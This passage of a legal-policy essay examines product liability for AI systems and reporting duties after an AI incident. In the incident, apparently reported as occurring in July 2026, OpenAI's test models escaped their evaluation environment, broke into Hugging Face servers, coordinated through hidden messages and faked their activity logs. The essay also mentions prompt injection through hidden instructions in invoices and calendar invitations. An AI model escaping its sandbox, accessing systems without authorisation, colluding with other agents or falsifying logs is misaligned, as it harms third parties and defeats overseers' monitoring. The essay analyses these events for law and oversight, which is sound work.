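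These rules worked against Lederle. By 1961 scientists had published several reports linking tetracyclines, the family of drugs that includes Declomycin, to changes in teeth or bones. One report found dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. In November 1962 Lederle proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines, but it kept selling Declomycin without one for another year. The judges concluded that Lederle knew of the danger by the end of 1962, whether or not it had known in 1960.

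The table shows how the three approaches treat a company that sold a dangerous product without an adequate warning.

| State of knowledge when the company sold it | Negligence | *Beshada* | *Feldman* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company knew of the danger | Liable if a careful company would have warned | Liable | Liable |
| It did not know, but could have found out | Liable if the injured person proves that it should have known | Liable | Liable, unless it proves that the information was not reasonably available |
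| Nobody could have found out | Not liable | Liable | Not liable, if it proves this |

*Feldman* is still the rule in New Jersey. Under the model jury instruction published by the New Jersey Courts, a maker had no duty to warn if it proves that it could not have known of the danger. But a federal district judge in New Jersey still applied *Beshada* in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), holding that asbestos makers could not use the defence even if the prohibition applied only to them.

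Pashman's worry about complicated trials also proved reasonable. Feldman won a later trial, and Lederle appealed. The case returned to the New Jersey Supreme Court, which approved another retrial in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1993) because of errors in the jury instructions. According to the court, the lawsuit was by then fifteen years old.

### Describing a danger as old or new

Under *Feldman*, calling a harm new helps a company defend itself, because if nothing like it had happened before, perhaps nobody could have discovered the danger. The company's lawyer therefore stresses whatever was different this time, while an injured person's lawyer looks for similar earlier harms to argue that the company should have expected this one and guarded against it.

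Both lawyers can be right, because the same danger may look old under a broad description and new under a narrow one. In 1963 the Food and Drug Administration accepted that tetracyclines could stain teeth, but told Lederle to leave Declomycin out of the warning because there was almost no clinical evidence about that drug. Lederle knew about the danger if it was described as tetracyclines staining teeth, but could say that even the regulator was unconvinced if it was described as Declomycin staining teeth. The judges preferred the broader description, largely because Lederle had used it in its own proposal.

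AI developers could have the same argument. "Software may do something its owner did not want" describes a danger as old as software, and is too broad to help a developer decide what to fix. But if risks were described as narrowly as "This model will obey hidden text in this supplier's invoices", nearly every failure would count as unforeseeable. Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. Under that test, a developer would struggle to call prompt injection unknowable, since developers have published warnings about it.

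A developer's knowledge also grows after release. If it asks users to report false or strange output through a feedback button, as Google does, their complaints may count as information under *Feldman*. That should not discourage it from collecting them, because a company is no better protected under the rule if it avoids information it could easily have obtained.

### Blaming the criminal

An old label can also help the maker if it names a crime. The maker can argue that the criminal's act was an intervening cause, meaning an event that followed the maker's own mistake and contributed to the harm, and that the criminal should bear the responsibility instead.

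In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), petrol leaked from a railway tank car into a street in Louisville, and a man struck a match, causing an explosion. He said he was lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway might be liable for the explosion if the man had been careless but not if he had been malicious, because it had no duty to anticipate a crime.

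Courts have since become much less willing to treat crime as unforeseeable. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, a crime does not excuse a defendant if the risk of that crime was one of the reasons the defendant needed to take care. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue Apartment Corp.* (1970), an intruder attacked a tenant in the hallway of her building in Washington, D.C. Her landlord knew of earlier assaults and robberies there but no longer employed a doorman and had left the entrances poorly guarded. A federal appeals court held the landlord liable.

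After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its owner, the Port Authority, sued companies that made the kinds of fertiliser used in the bomb, arguing that they could have made their products harder to turn into explosives. An appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the makers could not reasonably have foreseen such an attack. Victims also sued the Port Authority, whose security staff had warned in 1985 that somebody might drive a bomb into the public garage. In 2005 a jury gave the Port Authority 68% of the blame and the terrorists 32%. New York's highest court overturned that result in 2011, but only because the Port Authority had immunity as a government body.

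Even if a company should expect a crime, it does not have to make the crime impossible. After someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in 1982 and killed seven people, the manufacturer added three kinds of tamper-resistant packaging. In 1986 a woman died from another poisoned capsule. A federal judge dismissed her family's claim in *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) because the packaging was reasonably safe, even though a determined criminal had defeated it.

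A developer that calls the false $40,000 invoice a scam may therefore gain less than it hopes. Its lawyers can plead both that the attack was an ordinary fraud and that nobody could have expected it, but evidence for either claim undermines the other. The developer would do better to follow Johnson & Johnson and argue that it expected the crime and took reasonable precautions. That argument is stronger for a model that resists nearly all injections than for one that any patient criminal can deceive.

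American product liability law mainly covers injuries to people and damage to property. Under the economic loss rule, courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, and software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes. This is one reason the best-known product liability suits against AI companies concern deaths.

### Chatbots as products

After her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. She alleged that he had become dependent on the app and that its design was unsafe for children. She also sued Google, which had links to the company and its founders. The defendants argued that the app was not a product and that its output was protected speech.

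In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output was speech. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

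Conway's distinction works better for a missing age check than for the conversations, because a chatbot's words also result from choices about its design. The distinction should be easier to apply to agents, since an agent that unlocks a door or deletes a file is doing more than expressing an idea.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California for strict product liability and negligence. OpenAI answered that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had at least partly caused the harm, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. On the day the parents sued, the company had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That statement makes it hard to call such failures unforeseeable now, but it is weaker evidence of what the company could have known before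 April, the relevant time under a rule like *Feldman*.

Another suit combines an alleged defect with a crime. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's paranoid beliefs, including some about his mother. The companies can argue that the son was an intervening cause. Under the *Restatement* rule, that defence fails if the risk of violence was one of the reasons to design a chatbot that does not encourage delusions. A court could find that it was if the companies already knew of similar cases. That finding would go considerably further than *Kline*, where the landlord knew of crimes in a single building, because OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

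### Blaming the AI system

Air Canada tried a different defence in a much smaller dispute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the site said they could not claim it after travelling, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

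In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which he described as "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that the customer could not have been expected to check one page against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but the opposite view would be hard to defend, because it would let a company avoid responsibility for a statement by having software make it.

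California has put a similar principle into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. A company such as Amazon therefore cannot escape a Californian claim just by saying that its agent made the decision.

But Assembly Bill 316 preserves other defences, including those about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. It bars the easiest argument for a developer that calls a failure new, which is that the model acted by itself. The developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, the issue that mattered in *Feldman*, and may use the same evidence to do so.

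Some scholars would give AI agents legal duties of their own. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains a proposal to make agents "legal actors", which could break the law but would have no rights. The proposal is meant to define what it means for an agent to obey the law, not to excuse the companies behind it. It would do little for Moffatt, because an agent without money could not refund an air fare.

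### The European Union's new rules

The European Union settled several of these questions in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The old rules still apply to earlier products. But if a software update or an AI system's continued learning substantially changes a product, it counts as new from that moment, so a model released in 2025 could later come under the new rules.

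The directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It does not count information as a product, a distinction that resembles Conway's. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

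A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning, its connections to other products and its cybersecurity. According to the directive's preamble, a maker that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. Listing every conceivable problem in the instructions does not make an unsafe product safe.

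Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's part also does not reduce what the maker owes the injured person. The preamble gives the example of somebody exploiting a security flaw. Suppose a burglar hides instructions in a calendar invitation, a home assistant follows them and unlocks the door, and the burglar injures the resident. The assistant's maker could not reduce the compensation by blaming the burglar. The resident would still have to show that the assistant was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and her own carelessness, such as ignoring a security update, could reduce her claim.

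A maker can still rely on the development-risk defence, the European version of the argument in *Beshada*. It must prove that even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible anywhere would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, so it cannot plead that its own engineers missed a published paper. The relevant period lasts as long as the maker controls the product, including while it can still send updates. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore cannot rely on what people knew at launch if somebody described the flaw a year later and the developer left the model unchanged.

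An English case under the 1985 rules suggests another limit. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for much of the period it had no test to show which. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence does not cover a known danger, even if nobody can detect it in a particular item. By contrast, New Jersey's judges had refused in 1975 to impose strict liability for blood infected with hepatitis. On Burton's reasoning, a developer could not use the defence for prompt injection, because models are known to be susceptible even though nobody can tell in advance which message will work.

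Member states can narrow the defence further. They can keep existing laws that make companies liable even for undiscoverable defects, and introduce new ones for specific kinds of product if the public interest justifies them. Finland and Luxembourg had abolished the defence entirely under the old rules. A country could in principle abolish it for some AI systems, which would bring back the rule in *Beshada*.

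An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the company does not comply. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The preamble gives the example of having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can then try to disprove the presumption.

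However, the directive gives no compensation for many failures of AI agents. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for work, or data used for work even occasionally. If a freelancer's agent ruins her laptop and the files on it, she might be able to claim for the laptop but not for the files.

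Purely financial losses are also outside the directive. The manufacturer could not use it to recover its $40,000, and the woman whose agent bought a laptop she never wanted could not use it to recover her $900. A European company in PocketOS's position would have no claim under it for a deleted database. All three would have to rely on contract, ordinary negligence or other national law.

### Should AI have its own liability law?

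In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for some of the remaining cases. It would have covered national claims based on fault, including some for financial loss or discrimination, without introducing strict liability. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care and that this had probably influenced an AI system's output, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

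The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the proposal duplicated the product liability rules and added complexity. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over liability, including for harm during testing, before a product is on sale. In the same programme, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt. Testing is one such gap, because a maker is not liable under the 2024 directive if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

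People outside a transaction have the best case for special rules. A company that buys an agent can negotiate a contract, compare models or decide not to buy, but someone whose computer is damaged by another person's agent had none of these options. To prove negligence, she may have to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, which is difficult if researchers do not know how to prevent that kind of failure. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues more broadly that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for the harm those models cause.

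The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for controls on advanced AI, has written model bills for both approaches. One would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, without proof of negligence, a defect or an absence of human control, and would exempt deployers and users. The other, which is closer to *Greenman*, would classify advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. The institute presents this second bill as applying familiar doctrines, under which courts could divide the cost between developers, distributors and deployers. Calling a failure novel would have little effect under the first bill if the harm were large enough, but under the second it could still help a developer argue that the alteration was unforeseeable.

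The opposing view is that courts are adapting well enough. Conway applied product liability law to an app, and Rivers needed no special rule to hold an airline responsible for its chatbot. A separate regime would also require courts to decide what counts as AI, and whether the AI or something else caused the harm. Insurers and their customers may soon have to argue over the same questions under the new AI exclusions. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a different kind of federal law. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would clarify and strengthen the common law, the rules that judges develop from case to case, and would for three years prevent a patchwork of precautionary AI rules.

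Special rules can also protect developers. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give developers a safe harbour from some lawsuits if they published details of their models, including known failures. VentureBeat reports that they would lose this protection if they acted recklessly or did not update the documents within 30 days of discovering a flaw. Doctors and lawyers who used the models would remain liable to their patients and clients. The bill would reward developers for disclosure, but it would leave more of the remaining risk with professionals who cannot change the model.

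More recent proposals in Congress would extend developers' liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan presented in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. In November two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasises safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

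The liability clause protects strangers rather than customers, and strangers have the best case for special rules. It also makes lack of intention a condition of liability, when a developer might otherwise offer it as an excuse. The clause's scope will depend largely on whose intention counts. If a criminal's hidden instructions cause an agent to attack another company, the developer did not intend the attack but the criminal did. The developer could then argue that the clause covers malfunctions and not crimes. Congress could prevent this argument by adding a sentence like the European rule on third parties. The draft is not yet law, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

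## OpenAI's models and the Hugging Face intrusion: hack or loss of control

The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act would protect third parties, such as a company whose computers are attacked by someone else's AI model. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the models, and no human had told them to attack Hugging Face. Much of the argument since then has been about whether OpenAI had to report the incident to any government.

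### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit software weaknesses to retrieve a hidden answer. The company had left off some of the safeguards it applies to customers because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and looked for the answers on other companies' computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of this activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

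OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face over a weekend. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, collected passwords and copied a limited amount of private data. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to share what they learned through messages. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found the messages and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. The attack did not improve their scores. Most of the agents already had a correct answer, but some had read about the test online and wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they found it.

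Hugging Face noticed the intruders and announced the attack on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. They first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish the victim from an attacker and blocked requests containing real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

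At that point Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public.

### Intrusion, cyber incident or rogue AI

The event looked like a crime for five days, until OpenAI disclosed that the intrusion came from one of its own experiments. Hugging Face, an OpenAI business partner, had reported an intrusion by an "autonomous AI agent system" and said "the attacker" might have used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The disclosure changed the explanation for the intrusion but not what had happened on Hugging Face's servers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who said he strongly believed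 there was "no malicious intent", and adds that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described a "security incident during model evaluation" and an "unprecedented cyber incident". Both phrases place the event within computer security, although the second also stresses that it was new. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) used another familiar term, "breach". Other outlets preferred a newer label, "rogue". Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed this label to OpenAI, but in the statement she quotes, its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentions only a "significant security incident".

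By late August OpenAI was calling the event a "warning shot". It said the models' actions were misaligned with their tasks, and that current models present "the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It did not quite call the July event a loss of control. The event was a hack, and it was also a loss of control in the sense used here, because no human attacker directed the models.

The choice of label affected OpenAI's response before the models reached Hugging Face. In late May, one internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal server. The security team treated the crash as a security problem. It removed exposed passwords, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. Those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI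 now concedes that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals.

The repair was reasonable for a damaged server, but it did little about models that kept looking for ways around their limits. Within days they had found new ways. If the people who saw the behaviour in May and the people who repaired the server in July had been working on the same report, they would have had a good reason to keep the tests switched off.

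### Four kinds of "critical safety incident"

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with computation above a specified, very high threshold. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

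Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law defines four kinds of incident, and he was clearly right about the first three.

The first is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), resulting in death or bodily injury. Nobody was injured, and although the agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster, OpenAI has not reported that they took or changed any weights.

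The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists events that can create such a risk, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" and a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. What the models did fits this part of the definition fairly well. But the risk must also be one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm at Hugging Face was far smaller.

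The third is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI had lost control of its models, at least for a time, but again there was no injury.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists only these three. The statute has a fourth, which is the hardest to rule out. A developer must report a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. The exception is deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

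The law's exception for evaluations applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only if the evaluation was meant to bring out deception. Mission Local describes the law as covering only incidents that happen outside an evaluation, which would exclude the attack altogether. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour, and METR found that agents had left secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like a deceptive technique against whoever reads it.

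OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get test answers, not to deceive the company, or that stealing answers does not show a greater risk of mass death. The first argument is weak if the agents falsified records to hide what they were doing. The second is better, though it is awkward for a company that has described the event as a warning shot for the world. Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their findings, so he may not have known about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company, which is true but leaves the question about deception unanswered.

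Two other duties in SB 53 do not depend on the definition of an incident. Large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also follow their published safety frameworks. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint under the second duty. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control", and did not do so for its latest models. A developer can therefore give a novel label legal force by adopting it in its own framework, even if the same label in the incident definition applies only after someone is hurt.

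### How the injury requirement got into the law

The bill originally had a wider scope. In July 2025 the office of its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, gave examples of incidents that developers would have to report, including "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" (California State Senate page). Neither example mentions death or injury. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill as amended that September, records that recent amendments had limited certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

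*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Three trade groups still opposed it after the amendments, partly because a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days. The events of July give that objection some support, since OpenAI took more than a month to publish its full report. But the law allows a developer to send a first report and add to it later.

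Other bills would have made a report more likely. Wiener's earlier SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its definition included a model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the attack. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed that the attack increased this risk. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, partly on his record on AI, and had received support from employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

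New York's legislature passed a nearly identical definition in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53 but kept the 72-hour deadline. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so it could not have applied to the attack.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

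A "serious incident" is a malfunction or other incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face probably caused none of them. The strongest case is for a breach of the obligations that protect fundamental rights, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but Hugging Face had not established in July whether the agents had reached any customer's data.

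Article 73 would not have applied even if they had. It covers systems that are already on the European market and have a high-risk use, such as recruitment or medical equipment. An unreleased model taking a hacking test meets neither condition. The Act also largely excludes research and testing done before a product reaches the market. The article was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026, after the attack, and the European Commission had proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

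Article 55 of the Act fits better. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving such a model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was on the market, but the research model that did most of the damage was not. OpenAI would have had to decide whether an attack by both counted as an incident involving Sol. It did not mention a report to the AI Office in its July and August statements.

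### Breach notices and hacking law

Data breach laws generally put duties on whoever held the data. Under the EU's data protection regulation, an organisation has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. California requires companies to tell residents whose unencrypted personal information an intruder has acquired. American rules on reporting cyber incidents also apply mostly to victims, such as operators of critical infrastructure and publicly traded companies. Hugging Face promised to contact affected parties "as required". OpenAI said that the attack had not affected its own customers' data, so it had little to report under these laws, although it knew far more than Hugging Face about the cause.

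Criminal law applies to the intruder, but it requires a human being or a company with the necessary intent. The Morris case showed that a hacker without malice can still be guilty, so Delangue's remark is irrelevant. Criminal liability depends on whether anyone at OpenAI intended the models to enter Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI intended them to hack only the software in the test, whereas Morris had written his worm to enter other people's machines.

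The best evidence that anyone knew the access was wrong comes from the models. While preparing to use a leaked password, one agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written that, prosecutors would have a strong case. But the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's shopping agent as a tool, and on that view an agent's reasoning does not count as a guilty mind. Prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI's staff intended the access, and the warnings from May and early July suggest carelessness at most.

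Carelessness could support a civil claim. California's Assembly Bill 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the models had acted autonomously. But Hugging Face seems to have had little interest in suing, and it praised OpenAI's cooperation.

### Rules based on harm, mechanism or actor

The table compares what each rule requires with what was missing in July 2026.

| Rule | Main condition | What was missing |
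|---|---|---|
| SB 53, first three kinds of incident | Harm | Death, bodily injury or a catastrophe |
| SB 53, fourth kind | Mechanism: deceiving the developer | Arguably nothing, but OpenAI could dispute the increase in risk |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Harm, caused by a high-risk system | Serious harm and a high-risk system on the market |
| Data breach laws | Harm to personal data, reported by its holder | A duty on OpenAI |
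| Hacking law | Actor: someone who intends the access | Human intent |
| AI Kill Switch Act (a US bill) | Harm or mechanism, outside testing | A setting other than a test |

Rules based on harm are the easiest to apply, because people can usually agree on whether somebody died. But they don't cover near misses. Hugging Face lost little, partly because the agents were looking only for test answers. A model with the same access and a different goal could have altered software that thousands of other companies download.

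A rule based on mechanism can give a warning before anyone is hurt, but whoever writes it has to predict how models will fail. The AI Kill Switch Act shows the difficulty. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited the attack as an example of the danger. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that developers would have to report a loss of control or a model hiding its actions only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill, which the sponsors had drafted before the attack became public, might therefore not have required a report of the incident they cited. An exemption for tests makes sense while the test stays inside the laboratory, but it would be better to end the exemption once a model affects anybody else's computer.

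Rules based on the actor work well when a criminal is behind an attack, and they spare companies from prosecution for honest accidents. They work much less well when the intruder is software that nobody sent. In this case, the company that knew the cause had almost no duties, even though the victim did have them.

### Were the existing cyber rules enough?

It can reasonably be argued that ordinary security practice dealt with the attack. Hugging Face detected it, repaired the damage and warned its users within days. OpenAI's security team found the source, told Hugging Face and disclosed the flaws to the maker of the affected software. It also began notifying the owners of a few accounts that the models had used on other services. The public knew who was responsible by 21 July, one day after OpenAI made the connection and well within SB 53's 15-day limit. A mandatory report could hardly have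 come sooner, and the Office of Emergency Services has no obvious means of repairing Hugging Face's servers. California's government seems to have seen the problem partly as one of security. On the day of the hearing, the Governor of California (2026) announced a programme to help state agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators defend themselves against cyberattacks.

This argument is convincing for the repair of Hugging Face's computers, but much less so for finding out why the models behaved as they did, because OpenAI controlled how much the public learned about that. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although staff had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its repairs. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that this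 left open what OpenAI knew and when. Industry figures had asked for more disclosure from the start. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the announcement.

Voluntary disclosure is also unreliable, because a company can be open about an attack that its victim has already announced but much less open about one that nobody else has noticed. Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. The public did not hear about it for months. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

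Several authorities tried to get more information. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands from members of the US Senate, though Mission Local reports that Congress had obtained little. These inquiries began after OpenAI published its own account. A reporting duty would have given at least one agency a right to the facts before then, even if it could do nothing about the servers.

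### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's view that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed. The company had also opposed SB 1047.

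*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the request to the attack. SB 53 gives only limited support to a more suspicious explanation, that OpenAI wanted a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that a rich company can afford and its smaller rivals cannot. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and OpenAI's competitors in that group can also afford to comply. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but a report costs little compared with training a model.

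OpenAI may have had a different commercial motive. In a letter to Newsom a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had warned against a "patchwork of state rules" and asked California to harmonise its approach with national standards. A stronger SB 53 that other states copied would suit a company that wants to follow one set of rules. The gap that the attack exposed would still be worth closing, whoever benefits.

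The request came about ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, leaving very little time to pass an amendment. The definitions of an incident appear to be unchanged. Starting in 2027, SB 53 provides for the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to which developers and models the law covers, so the recommendations may not address the injury requirement.

Newsom acted without the legislature on 18 September. His executive order speeds up the state's oversight of AI, seeks independent safety audits and advances a proposal for an emergency "kill switch" (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*). It revives parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Five days later, he named the experts who would help carry it out (Governor of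 California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat their developers' security protocols. The governor's own emergency office had described a cybersecurity incident. The order's wording describes what the agents did, regardless of whether anyone was hurt. But an executive order cannot change the definitions in a statute, so a repeat of the July attack might still fall outside them.

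In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, called SB 53 a critical first step. It argues that California should ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and decide early how officials will sort the reports they receive. Sorting matters more if the legislature widens the definition, since an office that receives reports of every minor security lapse could miss an incident like the one in July. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

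### OpenAI's new containment rules

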